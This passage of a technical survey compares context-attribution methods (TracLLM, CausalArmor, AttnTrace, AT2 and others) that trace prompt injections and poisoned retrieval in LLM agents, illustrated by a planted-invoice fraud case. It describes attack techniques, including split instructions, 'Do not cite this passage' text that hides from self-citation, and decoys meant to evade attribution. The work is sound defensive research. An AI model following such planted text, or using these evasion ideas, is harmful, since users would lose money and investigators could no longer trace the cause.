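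The main evaluation used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two kinds of attack. In the first, the researchers chose five random places in a long document and at each inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer. In the second, called PoisonedRAG, they added five false texts per question to a database. The system then retrieved 50 texts from the database to answer each question. Each method had to name five passages. Precision is the share of the named passages that the researchers had planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method named.

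| Method | Precision, planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Recall, planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Precision and recall, PoisonedRAG (NQ) | Seconds per output (NQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 144 |
| Single-item | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Shapley, few orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 152 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 33 |
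| Model names its own sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.9 |

TracLLM found 89 percent of the PoisonedRAG texts on NQ, a set of questions from Google searches. The single-item score found 87 percent in about an eightieth of the time. The single-item score did so well, and leave-one-out so badly, because the researchers had planted five texts per question that could each produce the wrong answer alone. The ranking of the methods therefore depends heavily on how the attack was built. With one false text per question, TracLLM found 92 percent of the false texts and the single-item score found 78 percent, averaged over three datasets.

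The gap between TracLLM and the single-item score was widest when an attack needed two texts to work together. In one such attack on GPT-4o-mini, the first text gave Bob's favourite phrase and the second told the model to answer with it. TracLLM's recall was 0.95, compared with 0.14 for the single-item score. Plain Shapley values matched TracLLM in the main tests when computed from 20 sampled orderings of the texts, but on MuSiQue this took 1,876 seconds per output, compared with 404 for TracLLM. Even 404 seconds is slow, which is a reason to consider attention-based tools such as AttnTrace.

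Removing the five named passages also prevented most attacks. With three planted instructions on MuSiQue, the attack success rate fell from 0.77 to 0.03. But a fixed-length list will often include harmless items. With one false text per question, precision was only 0.18, because at least four of the five named texts had to be genuine. An investigator could use such a list to decide what to examine next, but would need a further test before attributing the attack to any one document.

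The same experiments show why the investigator should not rely on asking the model for its sources. When asked, GPT-4o named 88 percent of the false texts on NQ, but only 50 percent after the researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to each text. The designers of EchoLeak had relied on the same weakness. Planted text can still affect an ablation, since the model reads it in every run where it remains, but instructions in the text cannot prevent the investigator from removing it.

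Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM with Shapley values must find the responsible texts if *K* is at least the number of those texts and the output appears either exactly when all of them are present or exactly when at least one is. Real incidents may fit neither pattern. For example, the proof would not apply if the assistant needed the genuine invoice plus either B or C before it would pay the stranger.

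### CausalArmor: the user's request against the untrusted text

In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) use leave-one-out scores to stop attacks as they happen. They start from the idea that a user's request should be the main reason for any consequential action. They argue that when an injection succeeds, the request loses its influence and a piece of outside text drives the action instead.

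Their system acts whenever an agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or transferring money. Let *Y* be the text of the proposed action, including the reasoning that leads to it. For the user's request and for each untrusted span, the system computes the fall in log *P*(*Y*) when it removes that component, and divides by the number of tokens in *Y*. It flags a span if

span's score > user's score − τ,

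where τ is a margin that the operator can adjust. By default τ is zero, so the system flags any span that influences the action more than the request does. A second model then rewrites the flagged spans to remove instructions, a placeholder replaces the agent's later reasoning, and the agent chooses its action again.

Kim and colleagues divide by length so that the margin is comparable between short and long actions. At the default setting, the division makes no difference because the system divides both scores by the same number.

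Commercial models often don't provide the probabilities that this calculation needs, so a stand-in model, Gemma-3-12B, does the scoring. Kim and colleagues tried various stand-ins with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. Those with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. This is good evidence that the whole defence works, but weaker evidence that the stand-in's scores match those of the model that acted, as an audit would need.

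AgentDojo is a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. The table gives results for its standard attack.

| Agent | Attack success without and with CausalArmor | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with CausalArmor | Relative running time with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% and 0.6% | 53.6% and 56.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3% and 0.0% | 89.4% and 82.5% | 1.27 |
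| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% and 0.1% | 92.8% and 86.6% | 1.22 |

Attack success also stayed below half a percent on two further attack templates, one of which had succeeded 19 percent of the time against an undefended Claude 4 Sonnet. Kim and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary tasks as small, though the two stronger agents each lost six or seven percentage points. The low attack success rates don't prove that the attribution picks out the right span, because PromptArmor, which cleans every tool result without attributing anything, held the standard attack to similar success rates, though it was slower and completed fewer ordinary tasks.

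In the invoice case, the result depends heavily on how the emails reach the agent. Kim and colleagues' implementation treats each tool result as one span. If the mailbox search returned all four emails together, ablating that result would remove both B and C, and the score would be very large. The system would probably flag the search result, but it could not identify which email was responsible. In Yao and colleagues' terms, it would have found the injection point but not the source.

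Suppose instead that the agent opened each email with a separate call. The log scores for B and C would then be 0.065 and 0.021 before dividing by length. If removing the bookkeeper's request cut the probability of the payment to 0.05, the request would score 2.95. It would far outweigh either email, and the default rule would let the payment through.

Kim and colleagues recognise that an attacker could spread influence over several spans, and suggest scoring groups of spans in future. They expect such attacks to be hard to write, because in their tests a single piece of text usually triggered the harmful action. B and C are a different problem, since each is decisive by itself and removing only one does not reveal its effect. Ahad and colleagues find that the signal can also produce false positives on legitimate tool use.

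### What stands in the item's place

Every ablation compares the recorded context with a reference condition. The investigator could delete email B, correct its account number, or delete only the sentence telling automated assistants to use the new account without asking. Correcting the number tests whether the false information affected the output, while deleting the sentence tests whether the planted instruction did.

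If the payments to the stranger continue without the instruction but stop once the number is correct, the false information was enough to mislead the assistant. A filter for injected instructions would then be the wrong fix, and the company should check changes of bank details by telephone. To run this test properly, she would have to make the same change to C or remove it.

*AttriGuard* (2026) builds a similar distinction into a defence. It compares the agent's proposed call with what the agent would do if tool results still supplied the facts it needed for the task but could no longer steer it. To do this, the system weakens possible instructions in all tool results, without tailoring the change to a suspected attack, then replays the agent and checks whether it still proposes the call. This should protect the genuine invoice from suspicion, because its account number remains available.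 But the stranger's number might also remain available, because it looks like an ordinary detail of the task.

Removing a token can mean several things. Liaw and colleagues need to suppress tokens to varying degrees, and they note that researchers have not agreed on how to do this. They reduce the attention each token can receive, and warn that some other methods would violate the smoothness assumption behind their guarantee.

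### Where to cut, and what the cuts do to the rest

The investigator must also decide what counts as one item. ContextCite normally uses sentences, TracLLM's tests on long documents used 100-word passages, and CausalArmor uses whole tool results. Large items can mix innocent and malicious text, while small ones may depend on each other, for example, when one sentence announces a new account number and the next gives it.

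After finding a suspicious document, the system in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) masks a stretch of its text, reruns the model, and keeps halving the stretch to find the smallest region whose removal disrupts the bad answer. It reports this region separately from the text that appears to support the answer. The two can differ, so an audit should say which one it is quoting.

Cutting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of three sentences saying that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. The model then reads a false statement that nobody wrote, and any change in its output is partly a response to that statement. CausalArmor raises a similar worry when it measures the effect of the user's request, because without the request the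 model sees an agent working on a task that nobody set. Removing whole emails is safer, though a reply may make little sense without the message it answers.

A list of separate scores describes a context well only if the items interact little. For two items, the interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, here 0.95 − 0.93 − 0.89 = −0.87. The negative sign means the emails largely duplicate each other. The interaction would be positive for the two texts about Bob's favourite phrase, since neither has an effect without the other.

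Some methods estimate interactions directly. *SPEX* (2025) handles inputs of about 1,000 parts, and on long inputs it reconstructed models' outputs up to 20 percent more faithfully than methods that score each part separately. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), *SPEX* can need tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* needs fewer because it uses the fact that large interactions tend to contain smaller ones. With only four emails, the investigator can test all 16 combinations. Fifty retrieved documents form 1,225 pairs, not counting larger combinations, so she may do better to search the documents for the stranger's account number and remove every one that contains it.

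## Attention weights as a measure of influence

Ablation requires running the model many times, which can take minutes per output when the context has hundreds of items. Attention methods use the attention weights that the model already computes when it processes a context. If those weights show which items influenced an output, an investigator can identify the items with one pass, or a few dozen, over the recorded text.

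### How a transformer computes an attention weight

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the step in which one token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. Each layer contains several attention heads, which perform this step in parallel with different learned settings. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 1,024 attention weights for each pair of tokens.

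Suppose the assistant has reached the account number in its payment call. In each head, the model turns the current token's vector into a query, and the vector of every token so far into a key and a value. It then takes three steps:

1. It scores each token *j* by comparing the query with that token's key: βⱼ = ⟨*q*, *h*ⱼ⟩ / √*d*. Here *q* is the query, *h*ⱼ is the key and *d* is the length of these vectors. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way.
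2. It turns the scores into attention weights: αⱼ = exp(βⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(βᵢ). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to update the current token's vector.

The weights add up to 1, so each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If a head attends to three tokens with scores 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.79. If the second token's score rises to 2, the first token's weight falls to 0.47, although its own score is still 2.

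### Averaging the weights

The simplest attribution method feeds the model the instruction, the context and the recorded output in one pass. For each token of an item, it averages the weight that the output's tokens give to it, over all heads and layers. It then averages over the item's tokens:

score(*C*) = (1/|*C*|) Σᵢ ATTN(*C*ⁱ, *Y*)

Here *C*ⁱ is the *i*-th token of item *C*, |*C*| is the number of tokens in *C*, and ATTN is the average attention weight from the output *Y*.

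Wang and colleagues give two reasons why this score is noisy. First, attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often full stops, which they suspect the model uses to gather information from the sentence. Most of the other weights carry little information, so averaging over a long email dilutes the few that matter. Second, attention spreads out when several items could each have led to the output, as emails B and C could.

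### AttnTrace

Wang and colleagues designed AttnTrace to deal with both problems. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 40 percent of the context items at random, and combine them with the instruction and the recorded output.
2. Run the model over this text. Score each drawn item by the average weight of its five most attended tokens.
3. Repeat this 30 times. Add up each item's scores, counting zero when it was not drawn, and divide by 30.
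4. Report the items with the highest scores, normally five.

The random draw often separates items that compete for attention. If B and C were among 50 retrieved documents, C would be missing from 61 percent of the draws that contained B. AttnTrace thus removes items, as ablation does, but it doesn't measure whether the output becomes less likely without them.

The designers support this step with a proof about a single head. Suppose *m* tokens in the context could each induce the output. The largest weight that any of them receives, α_max, satisfies

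α_max ≤ 1 / (1 + (*m* − 1) exp[−‖*q*‖ √(2*m*) √(λ/*d*)]),

where ‖*q*‖ is the length of the query vector and λ measures how much the tokens' keys differ. If the keys are identical, λ is zero and the bound is 1/*m*, so ten such tokens get at most a tenth each. As the keys diverge, the bound rises towards 1 and no longer rules anything out. In an experiment, Wang and colleagues added more and more false documents to a context while removing as many genuine ones, and the largest weight on the false documents' tokens fell steadily.

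This weakness is milder than the corresponding one in leave-one-out scores. Sending an email twice can reduce each copy's leave-one-out score to zero, but it only roughly halves the attention each copy gets.

The defaults suit long contexts better than short ones. With only four emails, 40 percent rounds down to one, so AttnTrace would show the model each email alone and could not detect two emails that work only in combination. The scores also depend on chance, because an item appears in 12 of the 30 draws on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, but the formula always divides by 30. This can raise or lower an item's score by a fifth. Dividing by the number of draws that contained the item would fix this.

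### AT2: learning which heads to trust

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from the observation that attention heads have different functions. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini is given a football report and outputs the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head gives high weights to the three field-goal distances in the report, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. A plain average across heads gives all three equal weight.

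Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

score(*s*) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ *a*ₗₕ(*s*)

Here *a*ₗₕ(*s*) is the attention from head *h* in layer *l* to item *s*, and θₗₕ is the coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, AT2 performs 32 random ablations for each of 2,000 example outputs, as ContextCite does. It then adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources track the output's measured probability as closely as possible. This requires about 64,000 passes through the model, but only once. Scoring a new output takes less than half the time of a single pass.

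AT2's scores are therefore predictions of ablation effects, and an auditor can check them with a few real ablations. In tests on summaries and question answering, AT2 did about as well as ContextCite did when it used many ablations per output. Plain averaging did much worse on Phi-3.5-mini. But AT2 also assumes, like ContextCite, that effects add up, and this assumption fails for emails B and C.

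Cohen-Wang and colleagues also separate two meanings of attribution, since a source may have influenced a statement or may merely support it. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) uses pooled attention to find support, linking each sentence of a clinical summary to passages in the patient's documents and flagging sentences with weak links as possible fabrications. A doctor checking a summary wants supporting evidence, but the bookkeeper's company wants to know what influenced the payment. The genuine invoice would support much of the payment call whether or not it influenced the call.

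### Results on planted text

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on the two kinds of attack they had used to test TracLLM, again with five planted texts per question and five guesses for each method. The false documents in the table concern HotpotQA questions, whose answers combine facts from several documents.

| Method | Precision and recall, false documents (HotpotQA) | Seconds | Precision and recall, planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds |
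|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 22 |
| TracLLM | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135 | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 |
| Average attention | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 2 |
| AT2 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 |

AttnTrace found 95 percent of the false documents in about 10 seconds, while TracLLM found 80 percent in more than 100 seconds. AttnTrace's lead was much smaller for planted instructions, and on two other planted-instruction datasets the methods were within about a percentage point of each other. For prompt injection, AttnTrace's main advantage over TracLLM is therefore speed. AttnTrace's recall of 0.81 on MuSiQue is close to the maximum possible, because some instructions straddled two passages and there were about six passages to find with only five guesses.

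AT2 did better than plain averaging on instructions but worse on false documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that different attention heads matter for different tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that their coefficients transferred well between datasets, but those datasets contained ordinary questions and documents, with no attacks.

AttnTrace also worked when the attacker split an instruction into pieces. In one test, the attacker scattered four fragments through the text, and the model had to join two of them to recover the command. When allowed to name five passages, AttnTrace found 87 percent of the malicious ones on MuSiQue.

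The designers then tried to defeat their own method by optimising a planted text to trigger the attacker's answer while drawing as little attention as possible. The attack still worked in at least 94 percent of cases, but AttnTrace identified the planted text every time. They could not reduce the attention the text drew below about three times that of ordinary text and still trigger the attacker's answer. This is encouraging, but one failed search does not prove that no text can do both. An attacker might also add decoy passages that draw attention without affecting the answer, which would push the real instruction down AttnTrace's ranking.

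### Why a weight is not an effect

The main objection to all these methods is that an attention weight and a causal effect are different quantities. The argument runs as follows:

1. An item's effect is the change in the output when someone removes the item. An attention weight comes from a run in which the item was present, and involves no such comparison.
2. What a token passes on depends on its value as well as its weight. A token with weight 0.8 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.08, while one with weight 0.2 and a value of 3 contributes 0.6. (Real values are vectors, and contributions from different heads can also cancel out.)
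3. By the later layers, a token's vector may hold information from earlier text. The tokens of email C may carry something the model read in B, and so may the assistant's own reasoning note. Attention to those tokens then reflects B's influence but counts towards C or the note.
4. So an item can receive a large weight and have little effect, or receive a small weight and have a large one.

The third premise matters particularly for agents, which often write notes before they act. If a note has already repeated the account number and the investigator attributes only the number in the payment call, the note may receive attention that would otherwise have gone to the email. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports a related problem in models that reason about images, where passing scores back through the intermediate tokens helped recover evidence that direct attribution missed.

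Yao and colleagues add that even a correct score covers only one action. In their example of the poisoned download page, a contribution score might link the page to the wiping of the agent's memory, but it would not link the wiping to the earlier registration of the attacker's key.

The objection proves that attention weights aren't guaranteed to track effects, but they might still do so well in practice. Researchers argued about this in 2019, mostly over small text classifiers. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace found that weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and that one could often change them substantially without altering the output much. Serrano and Smith found that weights helped predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity to small changes, predicted it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied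 to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that whether attention explains an output depends on what one means by an explanation. An auditor who means the effect of removing an item can test directly whether attention weights predict that effect.

### Attention and ablation on yes/no questions

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran such a test to learn when an open model can be used to explain a closed one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main dataset, BoolQ, has 3,270 short passages, each with a true-or-false question. They removed one sentence at a time from the whole prompt, 27,516 sentences in all, and measured the change in log *P*(true) − log *P*(false).

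Attention weights could be read in only five of the models, four from the Qwen family and one Llama. The study then computed *r*², the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to another set explains.

| Comparison on BoolQ | Median *r*² |
|---|---|
| Two models' answers, all eleven models | 0.718 |
| Two models' ablation effects, all eleven models | 0.451 |
| Two models' average attention, five open models | 0.904 |
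| One model's average attention and another's ablation effects, five open models | 0.005 |

The open models attended to nearly the same sentences, but their attention explained almost none of the variation in ablation effects (0.042 for the best pair). The results were similar on three other sets of reading and reasoning questions.

The last row compares one model's attention with another model's effects, whereas an investigator with access to the weights would compare attention and effects within the same model. But the models' attention is so similar that attention would still be a poor measure of influence. For a pair of models with the median values in the table, the mathematics of correlation implies that the second model's own attention explains at most about 14 percent of the variation in its effects.

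Attention matches influence poorly partly because attention weights have no sign. A sentence that pushes the model towards "true" and one that pushes it towards "false" may both get large weights. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at the size of each effect, average attention explained 20 percent of the variation. Part of that came from the question, which draws the most attention and has the largest effect. Among sentences of the passage, average attention explained 12 to 14 percent.

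The same study also tested attention rollout, which multiplies the weights layer by layer to follow information as it moves between tokens. Rollout explained only 2 percent of the variation in the size of passage sentences' effects, even though it should help with the copying problem. Its scores were also almost unrelated to the plain averages, so readers can't interpret an auditor's attention scores without knowing how she combined the weights.

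Noise alone does not explain why the median agreement between models on ablation effects was as low as 0.451, because repeated runs of the same models agreed closely enough to allow values of at least 0.913. Chlenski and colleagues also shuffled one model's effects among sentences with the same position and role, in prompts where the models had given the same answers. Agreement after shuffling was 0.175, almost all of it due to the question sentence. For passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after. The models therefore respond to some of the same evidence, but they differ a good deal.

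Much of the 0.718 agreement on answers only reflects that both models output "true" for some questions and "false" for others. Among questions whose correct answer is "false", agreement on answers fell to 0.407, slightly below agreement on effects. The gap between the first two rows of the table may therefore not mean that models agree on the answer while disagreeing on the reasons.

### Reading questions and planted instructions

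AttnTrace's success is compatible with these results because the two studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether the highest scores went to text an attacker had planted, while Chlenski and colleagues checked whether scores matched the size and direction of every sentence's leave-one-out effect. Leave-one-out itself found only 27 percent of the false documents on HotpotQA, because four other false documents supported each one. A method that reproduced leave-one-out effects perfectly would therefore have failed the AttnTrace test.

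The outputs also differ. On BoolQ, the model produces a single word, "true" or "false", which it does not need to copy from the passage. On MuSiQue, the planted instructions spelled out the wrong answer that the model then gave. Some attention heads specialise in copying text from the context, so attention should easily find passages that contain the model's answer. A plain text search for the wrong answer would be a useful comparison. The invoice case resembles MuSiQue in this respect, because the stranger's account number appears in B and C and again in the payment call.

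The attacks also made the task easier because planted texts have strong effects, all in the same direction, while an ordinary passage contains many sentences with small effects of both signs. Attention weights have no sign, but this matters less when an investigator is looking for a few strong influences towards a known output. It would matter if the mailbox also held a warning never to accept new bank details by email. The assistant might attend closely to the warning and pay anyway, and the warning would then appear among the suspected causes of the payment.

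The evidence therefore best supports using attention to shortlist documents that the model drew on heavily. Attention is poor evidence of how much each document changed the output. Deciding which method to trust for injections would require measuring attention and ablation effects on the same attacks, including single planted instructions that the model attended to but did not follow.

### Stand-in models

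An investigator who lacks the weights of the model that produced an output must read attention in a different model. Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace outputs from closed models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. On MuSiQue, with three planted instructions per text, they found between 87 and 92 percent of the malicious passages, whichever of these models had produced the output. For GPT-5, removing the five passages identified this way cut the attack's success rate from 60 percent to zero. This drop is good causal evidence about the five passages as a group, because the ablation was done on GPT-5 itself.

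In another test, GPT-4o-mini peer-reviewed a paper containing a hidden instruction to praise it. The model strongly recommended acceptance. Llama-3.1-8B processed the 18,350 words in 36 seconds and gave the highest score to the segment with the instruction. Showing that the instruction caused the recommendation would still require generating reviews of the paper with the instruction removed.

Results from Chlenski and colleagues suggest caution outside such clear cases. On BoolQ, they compared the passage sentence with the largest ablation effect in Qwen 2.5-14B with the one in GPT-4o. In the third of questions where Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent in the rest. In that top third, picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o 63 percent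 of the time, and chance would give 29 percent. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict whether the two models would match.

The most relevant result for an audit comes from questions that a closed model answered wrongly. Among those in Qwen's top third, the two models' top sentences matched on 66 to 80 percent when Qwen made the same mistake, but on only 40 to 49 percent when Qwen answered correctly. An incident is usually a mistake, so the investigator should first check whether the stand-in, given the same mailbox, also pays the stranger. AttnTrace does not require this check, because it gives the stand-in the recorded output. She also cannot validate a stand-in by showing that its attention resembles another model's, because attention looked alike even in models whose ablation effects differed.

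### Further assumptions

Attention methods need the full text of the context and the output, which many audit logs lack. They also return a ranking even when no item is malicious, so Wang and colleagues suggest passing the highest-ranked items to a detector. Used alone, the detector DataSentinel flagged every clean long context as an attack. Given only AttnTrace's top three passages, it flagged 6 percent of clean contexts but missed up to 21 percent of attacks, depending on the type.

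The methods also assume that the model computes ordinary attention weights. Some software discards these weights to save memory, but an investigator can recompute them. Newer designs are harder to handle. According to *Trace as State* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview uses compressed and sparse forms of attention, GLM-5.2 uses a sparse form, and Qwen 3.7 Max uses both attention and Gated DeltaNet layers. Under sparse attention, a head reads only selected parts of the context. A Gated DeltaNet layer combines earlier tokens into a running memory and has no attention weights to average, so an average over the remaining layers would miss any influence that passed through that memory.

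*DeltaTrace* (2026) may offer a way around this. It works backwards from the output through both kinds of layer and gives each token a signed contribution, so it can separate text that supported the output from text that opposed it. In six tests that hide a fact in a long text, it recovered more of the relevant evidence than the methods it was compared with.

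## Testing whether an attribution is right

Researchers can't directly observe which email caused a language model to make a payment, so they test attributions indirectly in three ways. They plant a malicious text and check whether the method finds it, delete the items the method ranks highest and check whether the output becomes less likely, or check whether the method's scores predict the effect of ablations that weren't used to compute them. A method can do well on one test and badly on another, so an auditor who cites a success rate needs to know which test produced it.

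### Recovering planted text

Wang and colleagues used the first test for TracLLM and AttnTrace. If Γ is the set of planted items and Ω is the set the method names, its two measures are

precision = |Γ ∩ Ω| / |Ω| and recall = |Γ ∩ Ω| / |Γ|,

where the bars count the items in a set and Γ ∩ Ω contains the items in both. Suppose B and C are the planted items in a mailbox of fifty emails, and a method names five emails including both. Its recall is 2/2 = 1 and its precision is 2/5 = 0.4, the best possible for a method that must name five.

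The researchers know which items they planted, but not whether each one affected the output. If they plant five copies of an instruction, all five count as correct answers even if only one affected the output. The test can also mark a correct answer as wrong, as apparently happened when ContextCite traced the output to a genuine sentence in the Tupper Lake article.

A model can give the attacker's answer even without an attack. When Wang and colleagues planted three false documents per question on HotpotQA, the model gave the attacker's answer to 68 percent of the questions, but it also did so for 17 percent when they planted nothing. So up to a quarter of the apparent successes (17/68) could have happened without the false documents. For planted instructions, the rate without an attack was zero on all three datasets, so the instructions were necessary as a group, but this doesn't show which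 of them the model followed.

Some methods can do well on this test without using the output. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a file already known to be contaminated. It splits the file where the meaning of neighbouring words diverges, uses a trained detector to find segments containing instructions, and then looks for accompanying data that fits badly with the text after it. It needs no access to the model that acted, so it can locate an injected prompt but can't establish whether the model obeyed it.

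PromptLocate found injected prompts more accurately than leave-one-out, single-item and Shapley scores did. Jia and colleagues say this is because it is hard to choose a cutoff score that separates contaminated segments from clean ones, and because the scores become less informative when the model does not carry out the injected task. A low score for an instruction the model did not follow may be correct, or it may be a mistake, because an injection can spoil the user's task without accomplishing the attacker's. Counting how much injected text a method recovers does not distinguish the two cases. Tests may also overstate a method's reliability if the attackers in them do not try to mislead the investigator.

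### Deleting the top-ranked items

The second test does not depend on planting anything. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define the top-*k* log-probability drop as

drop(*k*) = log *p*(*Y* | full context) − log *p*(*Y* | context without the *k* highest-scoring items),

where *Y* is the recorded output. A larger drop counts as a better attribution.

In the invoice case with *k* = 1, a method that ranks email B first gets a drop of log(0.96/0.90) = 0.065, and one that ranks the newsletter first gets about zero, so the test barely separates a method that finds the fraud from one that misses it. With *k* = 2, removing B and C gives a drop of log(0.96/0.01) = 4.56, and the difference is obvious. But if removing the genuine invoice cut payments to the stranger to 0.40, because the assistant often found nothing to pay, the drop would be 0.88. The test with *k* = 1 would then score a method that ranked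 the printing supplier's invoice first above one that ranked email B first.

The deletion test also measures the same thing as some of the methods it is used to evaluate. When *k* = 1, the drop is the leave-one-out score of the top item, so no method can beat leave-one-out in this case, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an "oracle" here. Yet leave-one-out did very badly at finding planted documents.

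*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compares four methods and concludes that such tests tend to favour methods built on deletion. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the average drop for *k* = 1 was 92 for AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, and 45 for ContextCite. It was 3.5 for TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations. With a Llama model on the same questions, however, ContextCite beat AttriBoT.

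Another problem is that methods may delete different amounts of text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine softer deletion, which blanks out tokens at random with probabilities set by their scores. One version keeps the high-scoring tokens and measures how well the output is preserved (sufficiency). The other removes them and measures how much the output changes (comprehensiveness). A method that gives every token a high score keeps more tokens in the first version and removes more in the second, so it can look better without identifying which tokens mattered.

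On film reviews, the expected number of retained words ranged from 8 to 80, depending on the method. The highest number came from a control that gave every token a random score. This control ranked second out of eight on sufficiency, ahead of attention and several established gradient-based methods.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each score *s* to a power α, chosen so that the average of *s*^α equals a target share π. Squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.41. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the words. They repeat the test for π from 0.05 to 0.95, using two models and five datasets.

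With this correction, random scores came last on average for sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, which is closer to the ordinary deletion test, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. The real methods generally showed an advantage only when π was above about one half. None of these datasets involved attacks, and strong planted instructions may be easier to detect. Still, an auditor who reports a deletion result should also report the result of deleting the same amount of text at random. Fixing *k* does not keep the amount of text equal, because five long emails contain far more text than five short ones.

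### Predicting unseen ablations

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole set of attribution scores, not only the top few. Researchers draw random subsets of the context items and, for each subset, measure the probability of the recorded output when only its items remain. They also add up the attribution scores of the items in each subset to get a predicted effect. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the measured probabilities. It is 1 if the subsets rank in the same order on both and −1 if the orders are opposite.

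In the invoice case there are four subsets of the two suspects:

| Emails kept | Measured probability | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.495 |
| C only | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.455 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns of numbers have the same order, so both methods get a perfect LDS of 1, even though one gives email B a score of 0.06 and the other 0.495. A method that swapped the scores of B and C would still get an LDS of 0.8. The LDS therefore cannot confirm the size of any score or show that the two emails largely duplicate each other. An auditor who needs the sizes should also measure the errors in the predicted probabilities, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did when they chose how to fit ContextCite's linear model.

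The choice of subsets also affects what the test measures. If each of fifty emails has an even chance of removal, almost every test context will lack about half the mailbox. The investigator usually wants to know what would have happened with only one or two emails missing, and a method that predicts well for half-empty mailboxes may not predict well for that case. Random subsets also suit ContextCite, which learns its scores from them. In the comparison of four methods, it had the highest LDS for every combination of three models and three main datasets.

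### When the model already knows the answer

If deleting a document doesn't change the output, the document may have been irrelevant, or the model may have learned the same information in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* studied this with three models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one collection of cybersecurity documents and kept a second collection out of its training. They then built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, gave each one three passages from each collection, and compared the attributions before and after fine-tuning.

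The rankings changed considerably. The four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top of the list. The researchers also converted the scores into guesses about which collection each passage came from. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

The study treats a change in ranking as a fault, but whether it is one depends on what an auditor is asking. If she asks whether a passage supports the answer, she would want a stable score. If she asks whether the passage changed the output, its score should fall once the model has learned the content, because removing the passage then makes less difference. The near-chance result is also hard to interpret, because the labels record where a passage came from, and a model may already know facts from the second collection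 or have failed to absorb some from the first. The experiment does show that a low score doesn't prove that a passage is irrelevant.

The same study measured sufficiency and necessity separately. Before fine-tuning, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest for Qwen3-32B alone recovered all the accuracy that the full context added. Removing them from the context eliminated only 44 percent of that gain, because the other passages could supply much of the same information.

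A model's internal states may contain information about the source of its output even when attribution scores don't reveal it. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers on the internal states of three models. They first tested whether a model could recall a name without help. If so, they removed the name from a Wikipedia passage so the model had to complete the passage from memory; otherwise, they left the name in so the model had to get it from the text.

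Brink and colleagues' best classifiers for telling whether an answer came from the model's memory or its context reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96, where 1 means perfect classification of both kinds of answer. Classifiers that saw only the text reached 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain part of that performance. The training cases had only one source available, whereas an investigator may face cases where both were. The method also doesn't identify which document in the context was responsible. It might help with a false fact that also circulates online, but it is less useful for a stranger's bank account number, which the model is unlikely to have memorised.

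### False accusations and base rates

Most of these tests start with an output that the researchers know, or assume, came from an attack, but an investigator often doesn't know what caused a mistake. TracLLM and AttnTrace each return five items by default, so each would flag five messages even in a mailbox that contained no fraud.

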